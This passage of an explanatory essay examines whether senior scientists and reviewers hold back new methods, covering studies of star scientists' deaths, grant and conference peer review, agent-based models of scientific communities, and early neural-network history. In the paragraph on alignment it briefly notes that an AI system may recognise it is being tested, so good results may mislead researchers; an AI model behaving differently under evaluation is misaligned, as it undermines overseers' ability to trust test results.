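Nearly all of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. Non-collaborators' papers rose by about 11% after the deaths of stars under 61, and by about 1% after the deaths of older ones. Both estimates are imprecise, so the true gap might be smaller. But if ageing scientists were holding back their fields until they died, we would expect new work to increase most after the deaths of the oldest. The result doesn't support the idea that age is the problem, and neither do the studies of how quickly older scientists accepted new theories.

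The stars don't seem to have been relying on old ideas either. Azoulay and colleagues compared the age of the keywords on each star's papers with the age of those on other papers in the same subfield. After the deaths of the more cited stars, outsiders' work increased by about 21% where the star had been using newer concepts than others, and by 7% where the star had been using older ones. Two other measures gave smaller gaps in the same direction.

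More papers in one subfield may mean fewer in another. The researchers found no clear increase in non-collaborators' total papers or grants after a star's death, and concluded that work in the star's subfields had at least partly replaced work elsewhere. But this test covered only people who had published in the subfield before the star died. The researchers left out first-time entrants because they would have been in the sample only because of the death. Those entrants were responsible for most of the increase in the subfield's papers, and we don't know what they would otherwise have done.

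It is unclear whether science as a whole gains when a leading scientist dies. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in a working-paper abstract that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they left this out of the published abstract. In the published conclusion, they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous. Restricting entry to a young field might help its members build on shared methods, and the chance to lead a field might encourage scientists to take risks.

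They also warn against applying the result to other kinds of research, because biomedical scientists mostly work in small, fairly separate clusters. Where research requires very expensive equipment, the people who control access to it will probably favour insiders as successors. Fields in which people work alone may change more smoothly. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to research in companies. Both equipment and company research matter for AI, where the computers are expensive and companies do much of the leading work.

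### Later studies

Later work has mostly addressed other questions. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists works up to 2025 that cite the study, and none is titled as a replication. The later papers on the list whose titles mention a star's death are about co-authors and collaboration. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the study's subfields to forecast which areas of research will collapse, but only adjusts for the star's death. The evidence that outsiders' work increases after a star dies therefore comes largely from one dataset and one research team.

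*Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force* (Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) compares citations to papers by 720 elite life scientists who died prematurely with citations to similar papers by living scientists. After the deaths, the dead scientists' papers gained citations relative to the comparison papers, and the advantage lasted for up to ten years. It was largest for papers that had previously attracted little attention and for scientists who died young. The paper attributes the advantage largely to colleagues who promoted the work in memorials.

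After a star dies, outsiders may enter the subfield without citing the star, even as the star's papers become better known overall. This makes it harder to see the death as freeing the subfield from the star's ideas. The memorials might have drawn some newcomers' attention to the subfield, though neither study tests this.

The pattern may be different in economics. *The Life Cycle of Scholars and Papers in Economics* examined 428 papers by 16 well-known economists who died well before retirement, and found that about half the sample lost a significant number of citations. With only 16 economists, it is hard to tell whether the disciplines differ.

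A field can also change direction while its leading scientists are alive. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that established machine learning researchers lost influence after 2013 while still working in the field.

### Deterred entry and expert judgment

Lab Manager quotes a suggestion that stars may "discount 'foreign' ideas too quickly and for too long". The data don't show whether stars misjudged ideas in this way, because they don't include any star's opinion of any idea. Newcomers' papers could have increased just as much if the stars had been open-minded or had good reasons to doubt the newcomers' methods.

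Grant applications raise a similar problem. Undark describes a 2016 study by the NIH and the National Science Foundation into why older scientists received so much more grant money. It found that younger scientists applied less often, and there are no rejections to examine for applications that were never submitted. Azoulay and colleagues offer good but not conclusive evidence that outsiders with useful things to contribute stay out of an area while a star is active in it. To learn whether established scientists would have judged those contributions badly, we would need their assessments of actual papers and proposals.

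## How expert reviewers score new and unfamiliar work

Grant competitions, journals and conferences record experts' opinions of particular pieces of work, which the data on scientists' deaths lack. These records show that reviewers disagree a great deal. They also show that reviewers can be harsh on very novel ideas that have no results yet, though it is more difficult to show that this harshness is a mistake.

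### Unfamiliar ideas in grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, giving 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. This first stage of the competition asked only for ideas and hypotheses, so reviewers had no finished results to judge.

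Novelty raised a proposal's score up to a point, but the most novel proposals received lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misread ideas that fall outside the established way of thinking. But the experimenters could randomise only who read a proposal, not how novel it was. They tried to rule out other differences between the proposals, but they accept that highly novel ones may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores were accurate.

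Their other finding, that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, is firmer because it rests on the random assignment. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, about the same as the novelty penalty. The likely reason is that specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. In a simulation that counted only the closest experts' scores, proposals moved by more than 30 places in the ranking on average. The specialists' ranking also seemed more meaningful than one averaged over a larger and less expert group, especially among the best proposals. So the specialists' harshness was at least partly informed, but it is unfair when one proposal happens to get specialists and another gets more lenient reviewers who know the area less well.

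An outsider's proposal may lose points for its novelty but regain some because few reviewers know enough to list its faults. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

Panels usually talk before they decide, and this may add to the caution. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators could revise their scores after seeing other people's. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Such an exchange would therefore tend to lower the scores of proposals that reviewers disagree about. A mistaken rejection can also be permanent. Boudreau and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research behind them.

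### Reviewers who favour their own area

On NIH grant panels, by contrast, reviewers favour applicants whose projects are in their own area, as Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, shows. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that panel members are both better informed and more biased about such projects.

The draft covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison could not separate favouritism from quality. Permanent panel members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were related to the same total number of panel members but to different numbers of permanent ones. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of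 funding by 3.1%, as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in the quality of the application would.

To measure quality, Li looked for papers on the proposed work that the applicant published soon after the review, whether or not the NIH funded it. This works because the NIH expects such strong preliminary results that applicants often submit research they have nearly finished. Scores tracked quality over 50% more closely for applicants who worked in the same area as at least one permanent member. If panels had treated these applicants like everyone else, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%. In the published version, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

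Boudreau's reviewers were harsh on their own specialty and Li's were lenient, possibly because the medical school hid the applicants' names, while NIH reviewers have to assess the applicant as well as the project. Li's measure of relatedness also depends on whose work a reviewer cites, so it may partly capture respect for a person or a school of thought, whereas Boudreau and colleagues measured how close the subject matter was. A scientist could easily be strict about the details of a neighbouring project and still want the field to get the money.

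Both results matter for someone with an unusual method. The panel members best able to recognise a good idea are those who do related work, and nobody may be doing work related to a new approach. Li's method can't test that case well because it depends on applicants having almost completed the work without the grant.

### Novelty in finished papers

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that novel papers are riskier because their citations vary more, and that recognition comes late. Novel papers are less likely than others to be among the most cited over a short period. They gain significantly more citations in other fields but not in their own, and they usually appear in journals with a lower impact factor (average citations per paper) than expected.

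This may mean that leading journals reject novel work, but published papers alone can't show that, because the researchers may never have submitted to those journals. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (*Is novel research worth doing?*, 2022) obtained submission records, including rejections, for 20,538 manuscripts sent to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. They scored a manuscript as novel if its reference list paired journals that other researchers rarely cite together.

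The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, where the average acceptance rate was 32%. Much of this advantage came from editors, who sent novel manuscripts out for review more often, by 14.5 points at *Cell*, and accepted more of them even when the reviewers were equally enthusiastic. Across the journals as a whole, reviewers' recommendations had no strong connection with novelty, though reviewers for the physics journals preferred novel manuscripts.

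Editors favored familiar work more strongly, however. Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional pairings had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional. A paper can be both novel and conventional on these measures if it makes a few rare connections within a well-known literature. An approach that breaks with most of that literature would not benefit in the same way. The novelty measure would also miss a radical idea in a paper that cites the usual journals.

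The grant and journal findings are compatible, because a finished paper contains results that can persuade a sceptic, while a sceptic reading a proposal has to imagine them. In the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy similarly suggests that novel ideas may still be disfavoured at earlier stages. If a penalty exists, it probably falls mostly on work that nobody has done yet, where a mistaken refusal leaves no evidence of the mistake.

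### How often machine learning reviewers disagree

Machine learning conferences review and publish much of the research that journals would handle in other sciences. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, gave about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second accepted only 22 of those. Two committees choosing at random, at the usual acceptance rate, would have disagreed on about 36%.

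NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with about 35% expected by chance. In both years, roughly half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review with new reviewers.

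Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

y = f + b + ε

Here f is the part of the score that all of a paper's reviewers share, b is how generous a particular reviewer is with every paper, and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The variance of f was 1.28 and that of ε was 1.27, so after adjusting for reviewers' generosity, half the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share. The shared half doesn't necessarily measure quality, because if every reviewer distrusted a certain kind of method, that distrust would also be part of f. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate this with two imaginary committees that accept papers for having many references, and so agree perfectly on a poor selection.

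As an outside check, they counted citations seven years later. Among rejected papers, scores correlated weakly with citations (0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. Part of the difference may arise because nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Reviewers were also asked whether a paper was different enough to have a major impact. Their answers did predict citations among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.16.

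Reviewing seems to be noisier at more recent conferences. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fits a statistical model to ICLR's public first-round ratings. It estimates that the correlation between two ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027, as the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. In a simulation of the 2027 conference, a second set of reviewers would accept 47% of the papers the first set accepted, compared with 32% if they chose at random. The spread of opinion about any one paper barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but high marks became rarer and more papers ended up close to the cutoff, where one strict or lenient reviewer can settle the outcome.

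Discussion makes the reviewers of a paper agree more. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered only 1.5% after the authors replied, the opposite of what the grant evaluators did. A good reply can correct a reviewer's mistake, but agreement within a group doesn't prove that it did. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion barely increased agreement between the committees.

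### Notable rejections

*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that machine learning conferences rejected. NeurIPS 2014, the conference with the duplicate committees, rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, a way to train a small network to imitate a larger one. ICLR 2015 rejected Adam but then reversed the decision, and Adam became one of the most widely used procedures for adjusting a network's numbers during training. ICLR 2021 rejected distributed Shampoo, another training procedure, which later won a competition for such methods.

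Reviewers disagree so much that we should expect some future classics to be rejected even if no reviewer dislikes new ideas. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulations, a paper in the top tenth for quality had a one-in-eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one-in-four chance in 2027. At the 2027 rate, about five of every twenty future classics would be rejected on first submission. To show that reviewers penalize novelty, we would need evidence that classics are rejected more often than equally good papers with familiar methods, or that reviewers objected to what was new in the classics.

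Rejection also doesn't usually stop a paper from coming out. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared elsewhere, many at other leading venues. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. The knowledge distillation paper, which the conference had rejected, circulated online in 2015 and became very influential.

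Reviewers also accept flawed work, which is the main concern of Schaeffer and colleagues. ICML, another large conference, gave an award to a 2022 paper presenting a technique called dataset condensation as a way to protect private data. Other researchers then showed that the technique gave no more privacy than a naive alternative and that a standard method performed better.

### Do review scores miss the most influential papers?

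Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried to go beyond individual cases by comparing scores with later influence for papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, 36,113 in all. The main measure of influence is a relative of the disruption index. A program follows chains of citations and learns two lists of numbers for each paper. One list, p, places the paper among the work it builds on, and the other, f, places it among the work that builds on it. The measure is then

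Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|)

which is high when the later work lies in a different direction from the earlier work. Reviewers' average scores had essentially no relationship with Δ. Neither did the amount by which reviewers disagreed. The correlations were no larger than 0.005 in either direction.

But the measure is unreliable. When Huang calculated it twice with the same settings, changing how the program generated its citation chains, the two rankings of papers had a correlation of about −0.15, so knowing a paper's rank in one was almost no help in predicting its rank in the other. The measure also ignores all citations from outside ICLR, and only 62% of the submissions received a value. It puts a prize-winning 2021 paper on the mathematics of diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, at the 26th percentile, although Huang thinks that paper shaped the field.

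Setting these problems aside, we can estimate how much ordinary noise would weaken a real correlation. Suppose the true correlation between quality as reviewers see it and later influence is 0.3. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2014 had a correlation of 0.55, and Δ correlated with itself about as strongly when Huang changed only the random starting point. Noise of that size in both measures would reduce 0.3 to about 0.17, which would be easy to detect in a sample of thousands. So either Δ is much less reliable than this, as the other comparison suggests, or reviewers' scores have little to do with what it measures.

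Even a true zero correlation between review scores and disruption would not show a bias against new directions. A penalty for new directions would, on its own, lower the scores of disruptive papers and make the correlation negative. We would expect zero if reviewers can't foresee disruption or aren't trying to. It could also arise if they reward good new ideas and punish strange ones equally. Huang prefers a modest interpretation, that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit.

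Huang identifies 1,119 papers whose influence far exceeded their scores, but selected them for having a high Δ and weak or contested reviews. This selection guaranteed the gap, so the gap isn't independent evidence of a mistake.

### Equal scores and unequal decisions

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) looks for bias more carefully, by comparing papers that reviewers scored equally. It covers 10,416 ICLR submissions close to the cutoff, where a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. Chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than other papers with the same scores. ICLR hides authors' names, but many authors post their papers online before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points for papers that had been posted and 0.2 points for the rest.

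Like Lord Rayleigh's anonymous paper, this suggests that names matter. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the chairs were making mistakes by examining what happened to the papers afterwards. If chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' rejected papers should have done better than other rejected papers, and their accepted papers better than other accepted papers. The researchers found no reliable sign of this in 27 such tests, covering prestige, country and gender. Chairs may have been using an author's institution as a reasonably accurate clue to quality, a practice that anonymous review is meant to prevent. The same design could test for a novelty penalty by comparing how novel and conventional papers with equal scores fare after rejection.

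Papers with similar scores are also accepted at different rates depending on their topic. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 50,289 ICLR papers in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*. Among papers scoring about 5.0 in 2026, acceptance rates typically differed by 6 percentage points between two topics. That year ICLR accepted 32.5% of papers in ten new, fast-growing topics, such as giving models more computing time to answer a question, and 24.6% in ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking, although the two groups had nearly the same median score.

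That is the opposite of what Planck's principle would suggest, but it is weak evidence about novelty. Xu and colleagues chose new topics that had grown, which excluded those that never caught on. By the time a topic has 300 submissions a year, a paper on it can be routine. The growing topics may also have attracted better submissions, a difference that reviewers' scores might not fully reflect.

There is little evidence on whether reviewers treat safety or alignment papers differently. The closest official category in Xu and colleagues' data, "Societal/Fairness", was among the three most disadvantaged, but ICLR used that label only in 2024 and authors may have understood it in different ways. Papers on reducing hallucinations, where a model states falsehoods confidently, had an acceptance rate of 28.7% in 2026, almost exactly the average. Huang lists "Safe RL", which trains systems by reward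 while limiting dangerous actions, among the topics that reviewers undervalued, but the gap was small and depends on the unreliable Δ. One of ICLR 2025's best papers, on making safety training in language models affect more than the first few words of an answer, had failed to get into NeurIPS the year before, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Its senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly. Because half the accepted list is open to chance, one such reversal is not evidence about how reviewers treat safety research in particular.

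### Noise, a novelty penalty and favouritism

Reviewers can reject a good new method because their scores are noisy, because they share a dislike of unfamiliar work, or because they prefer their own area. A single rejection looks the same in each case, but adding reviewers would help only with noise.

Suppose a paper deserves a 7, the cutoff is 6.5, and each reviewer's score varies around the right value with a standard deviation of 1.5. The paper's average score falls below the cutoff about 28% of the time with three reviewers and about 12% of the time with twelve. If every reviewer also takes off one point because the method is strange, three reviewers reject the paper about 72% of the time, and twelve reject it about 88% of the time. With this shared bias, adding reviewers makes the decision more consistent but more often wrong.

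Resubmitting a rejected paper has a similar limit. If the rejection was due only to noise, the paper has a decent chance at the next conference. Adam and knowledge distillation, for example, needed few people to believe in them before they spread. But if the whole field penalizes a paper, it will face the same penalty at every conference. Cortes and Lawrence therefore argue that some inconsistency is useful, since it can stop reviewers from always excluding the same kind of paper.

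Favouritism helps applicants whose area has two influential members on the panel and hurts those whose area has none, however many other reviewers read the application. A funder could reduce this bias by excluding reviewers with a stake in the area, but by Li's figures the loss of knowledge would slightly outweigh the gain in fairness. The funder could also add a specialist from the applicant's own area, if the method is old enough to have specialists.

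## When holding on to an old approach is reasonable

Experts who reject a method that would have worked may still have judged it as well as anyone could. If most new methods fail, even good judges will reject some that would have worked, though nearly all their rejections will be correct.

### Mostly right, with many successes missed

Suppose a field's experts assess 1,000 new methods, accepting 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. These figures are invented, because studies of real reviewers mostly measure disagreement and later citations, neither of which gives error rates. The table compares a case where 5% of the methods are good with one where 20% are.

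| | 5% would succeed | 20% would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Good methods accepted | 30 | 120 |
| Good methods rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Bad methods accepted | 95 | 80 |
| Bad methods rejected | 855 | 720 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 98% | 90% |
| Share of accepted methods that succeed | 24% | 60% |

The experts are equally skilled in both cases, and in both they reject 40% of the methods that would succeed. They are six times as likely to approve a good method as a bad one, so their approval multiplies the odds of success by six. Odds of 1 to 19 (a 5% base rate) become 6 to 19 (24%), and odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 6 to 4 (60%).

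In the first case, a list of vindicated ideas would include the 20 good methods that experts rejected and leave out the 855 bad ones. But the 98% figure overstates the experts' skill, because someone who rejected every method without reading about it would be right 95% of the time.

Two people can also read the evidence in the same way and still disagree. An incumbent who remembers many failures might assume that 5% of new methods are good, while a newcomer assumes 20%. If both then see a result that is six times as likely from a good method as from a bad one, the incumbent gives the method a 24% chance of being good and the newcomer 60%. At least one of them is wrong about the base rate, but few fields keep the records of failures needed to tell which.

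Whether experts should be more lenient also depends on the base rate of good methods. Suppose they relax their standard and accept 80% of good methods and 30% of bad ones. At a base rate of 5%, they gain 10 successes and 190 failures, or 19 failures for each extra success. At 20%, they gain four failures for each extra success. If a success does ten times as much good as a failure does harm, they should relax their standard at the 20% base rate but not at 5%. An inexpensive pilot study would reduce the harm from a failure and strengthen the case for leniency.

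It may be worth having a few people work on a method even if it is unlikely to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes models by Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens in which scientists spread across rival approaches because they want credit. Suppose the old approach has an 80% chance of solving a problem, the new one has a 20% chance, and everyone using the successful approach is equally likely to get the credit. If 95 of 100 scientists use the old approach, each has less than a 1% chance of getting the credit, while each of the other five has a 4% chance. Scientists who want credit should keep switching until about 20 use the new approach. In later simulations, this incentive worked less well when scientists knew little about what others were doing.

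### How a field can give up on a better method

So far, the experts have judged each method once. In practice, a field keeps learning about a method only while someone is using it. Kevin Zollman, the philosopher quoted earlier, explored the consequences in a 2010 computer model.

In Zollman's model, a group of scientists chooses between two methods, one of which works slightly more often. Nobody knows either success rate. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of each method, which works like an imaginary record of past successes and failures. In every round, each scientist picks the method that looks better to them and uses it 1,000 times. They then add their own results, and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, to their record. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

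*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) illustrates this type of model with doctors who can prescribe a familiar drug or a new one. Suppose a doctor expects the old drug to work 50% of the time and starts with an opinion of the new drug as if it had worked in 3 of 5 patients, or 60%. The new drug works 55% of the time, but by bad luck it helps only 3 of the next 10 patients. The doctor's estimate falls to 6 successes in 15, or 40%, so the doctor returns to the old drug. If all the other doctors started with similar opinions and saw the same results, they go back too. Nobody then prescribes the new drug, so no further results can correct the mistake.

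Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. Scientists in the ring took longer to agree but settled on the better method more often. An unlucky batch of results reached fewer people there, so somebody was more likely to keep using the better method until its advantage showed.

Stubbornness can have the same effect. If the doctor's opinion had been as strong as one based on 3,000 successes in 5,000 tries, the 10 disappointing patients would have lowered the estimate from 60% to 59.9%, and the doctor would have carried on. But when Zollman combined very strong opinions with limited communication, many groups still disagreed at the end. Groups benefit from what he calls "transient diversity", in which people pursue both methods long enough to compare them properly and then agree.

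Zollman's result justifies some stubbornness, but not a refusal shared by a whole field. In the model, initial opinions are random, so some scientists are attached to each method. If everyone were attached to the old method, nobody would produce results from the new one, and stubbornness would only prolong the mistake.

Scientists may also have too little reason to explore. A researcher who tries an unpromising method gives up time that could have gone to a more promising one, while everyone can learn from the results. In a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists therefore left exploration to one another and did less of it than was best for the group.

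### A narrow range of cases

Rosenstock and colleagues reran this type of model with different numbers and found that limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning there were few scientists, small batches of data and two methods of nearly equal quality. Zollman had set the methods' success rates 0.1 percentage points apart. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage fell below 2% when the gap was one percentage point, and disappeared when it was 2.5 points.

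A small gap in success rate takes far more tries to detect than a large one. If a method works about half the time, an estimate of its success rate from n tries has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 0.5/√n. For a gap of d to be twice that size, n must be about 1/d². Detecting a gap of 0.1 percentage points therefore takes about a million tries, while a gap of 2.5 points takes about 1,600. Ten scientists who each use the new method 1,000 times produce 10,000 results in a round. That is plenty to detect the larger gap, but the smaller one takes about a hundred rounds, and they have many chances to be misled by unlucky results before then.

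Limiting communication can also make a field much slower to settle on the better method. With 100 scientists and the 0.1-point gap, Rosenstock and colleagues found that groups sharing everything chose the better method 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring always chose it but took 1,977 rounds. They suggest that a field with a hard problem should share all its data and either rely on scientists who are stubborn or like to explore, or demand more evidence before it drops a method. They therefore object mainly to limiting communication, and their results don't rule out a benefit from some stubbornness.

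*Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) changed several of Zollman's other assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on context. When the simulated scientists hesitated before leaving a theory, fully connected groups did better than less connected ones. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that diversity matters little for easy problems. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting what volunteers knew about one another's results sometimes helped the group solve a search problem. However, the volunteers had a clear score to aim at, which scientists often lack.

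A small range of settings in a model could still include many real fields, since researchers may spend much of their time on hard problems. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody has a good sense of which real communities the models represent. Historical examples would help, but Zollman's own, research on stomach ulcers, has not held up well. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacterium that Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified in the 1980s as the major cause of ulcers. In Zollman's account, Palmer's study was so influential that researchers gave up on bacteria for decades.

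Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Researchers had apparently already dropped the bacterial hypothesis, because early studies blamed the wrong bacteria and others failed to reproduce the results. Surgeons had also found that they could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example of Zollman's model will be easy to find, because when many people read a mistaken study, somebody is likely to notice the mistake. What the model describes could therefore happen, but we don't know whether it often does.

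### When senior scientists choose their successors

In Zollman's model, stubborn scientists influence their colleagues only through the results they produce, but real senior scientists also help decide who gets hired. The economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat studied this influence in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018).

In their model, one of two paradigms describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their adviser's paradigm for life. When a student comes up for tenure, a randomly chosen senior scientist decides, slightly favouring candidates who share the scientist's paradigm.

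Akerlof and Michaillat borrow the idea of power from statistics, where it means the probability that a test rejects a false hypothesis. The power of the tenure test, P, is the probability that an unbiased evaluator would deny tenure to a candidate from the worse paradigm. F is the probability that the same evaluator would deny tenure to a candidate from the better paradigm. The difference, P − F, measures how well tenure decisions distinguish between the paradigms. It is small if the evidence is weak, or if evaluators have good evidence but don't use it.

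In an earlier version, *Beetles* (2017), Akerlof and Michaillat represent bias in the simplest way. An evaluator raises the chances of candidates from their own side by an amount e and lowers the chances of the others by e. If s is the share of senior scientists who hold the better paradigm, the chances of tenure are:

Better paradigm: 1 − F − e(1 − 2s)

Worse paradigm: 1 − P + e(1 − 2s)

The better paradigm gains ground whenever its candidates have the higher chance, which means whenever P − F is greater than 2e(1 − 2s). If e is less than half of P − F, this is true for any share, and the better paradigm always wins in the end. If e is larger, the better paradigm wins only if its initial share is above

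s* = ½ [1 − (P − F) / 2e]

Suppose unbiased evaluators would turn down 50% of candidates from the worse paradigm and 40% from the better one. Bias raises a candidate's chances by 10 percentage points if the evaluator shares their paradigm and lowers them by 10 if not. Then s*, the share of senior scientists above which the better paradigm spreads, is 25%. If only 10% hold the better paradigm, its candidates have a 52% chance of tenure and their rivals 58%, so the better paradigm dies out. But if a new instrument or experiment leads unbiased evaluators to turn down 70% of candidates from the worse paradigm, those candidates' chance of tenure falls to 38%, and the better paradigm spreads. The 2018 version makes bias proportional to the original probabilities, which changes the formula but not the pattern.

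In the model, the better paradigm always wins if there is no bias, and low power only delays it. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that a lack of experiments in the social sciences also does no more than delay the better paradigm. But when power is low, a little bias is enough to keep it from ever winning.

However, Akerlof and Michaillat assume that senior scientists never change their minds. The British scientists who accepted evolution within a decade did not behave this way, and because the assumption builds in Planck's principle, the model can't be evidence for it. *Beetles* also considers what happens if some students reject their adviser's paradigm. If enough do, the trap disappears, and the better paradigm ends up with a majority whatever its initial share. A small number may be enough. In the example above, if two students switch sides for every hundred who follow their adviser,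 supporters of the better paradigm eventually hold about 97% of senior posts, even if they start with almost none.

Their historical cases illustrate both causes of low power. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but it spread rapidly only after 1609, when Galileo's telescopes revealed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus. Until then, the field kept the worse theory, however reasonable each astronomer's doubts were.

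In breast cancer surgery, evidence was available but had little influence. Cleveland Clinic figures published in 1961 showed that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation, saved no more lives than less drastic surgery, yet in 1968 it still made up 86% of breast cancer operations. Trainees became surgeons by showing they could perform it, so evidence against it did not hold back its supporters' careers. A randomised trial confirmed the earlier figures in 1981. Surgeons had some reason to want better evidence than a comparison of matched patients, but many also opposed the trial that would provide it. Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't show how often fields keep using inferior methods.

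### How quickly and clearly evidence arrives

When evidence quickly separates good methods from bad ones, stubbornness makes little difference in either model. Chemists could test the oxygen theory by weighing substances before and after burning, and few resisted it for more than a decade. In Zollman's model, such evidence leads everyone to the better method even if no one is stubborn. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, it outweighs the evaluators' bias.

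With weaker evidence, stubbornness can help or do lasting damage, depending partly on how long the evidence takes to build up compared with the length of a grant or the years before a tenure decision. The scientists in Zollman's model can stay in the field for 10,000 rounds, and even the stubborn ones change their minds if enough results go against them. But if it takes ten years to show that a method works and its supporters come up for tenure after six, evaluators have to rely mostly on their existing opinions. The people who would have produced the missing evidence may then lose their jobs.

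A scientist who continues with an old method is easier to defend than one who uses a committee seat to stop others from trying a new one. Continuing adds to the evidence about the old method, whereas blocking the new one prevents the field from finding out how well it works. Persistence also has a drawback, as Wu and O'Connor point out in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, because whatever keeps a field diverse can delay agreement on a theory that works.

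Alignment has several features of a hard problem in Zollman's sense, with few researchers, limited data and agendas whose prospects are difficult to tell apart, so some researchers have reason to persist with unfashionable agendas. Alignment also has few funders, so a bias they share could do the kind of damage that Akerlof and Michaillat describe. But Zollman's scientists always know whether a method has worked on a given occasion, and need only more results to learn how often it works. In alignment, a system may recognise that it is being tested, so more good results won't necessarily correct a mistaken belief about a method.

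## Neural networks before 2012 and the reasons experts gave for rejecting them

Most experts in artificial intelligence turned away from neural networks around 1970 and again around 2000, but since 2012 neural networks have taken over most of the field. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made a remark about networks with more than one layer. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". To judge the remark, we need to separate what Minsky and Papert had proved from what they suspected.

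### What one layer can compute

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that makes decisions by adding up evidence. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, θ. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

and 0 otherwise. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are on, so the perceptron computes "and". The machine learns by adjusting its weights after mistakes. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights does a task perfectly, this procedure will find one after a finite number of steps.

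But for some tasks there are no such weights. The simplest is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is on.

| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
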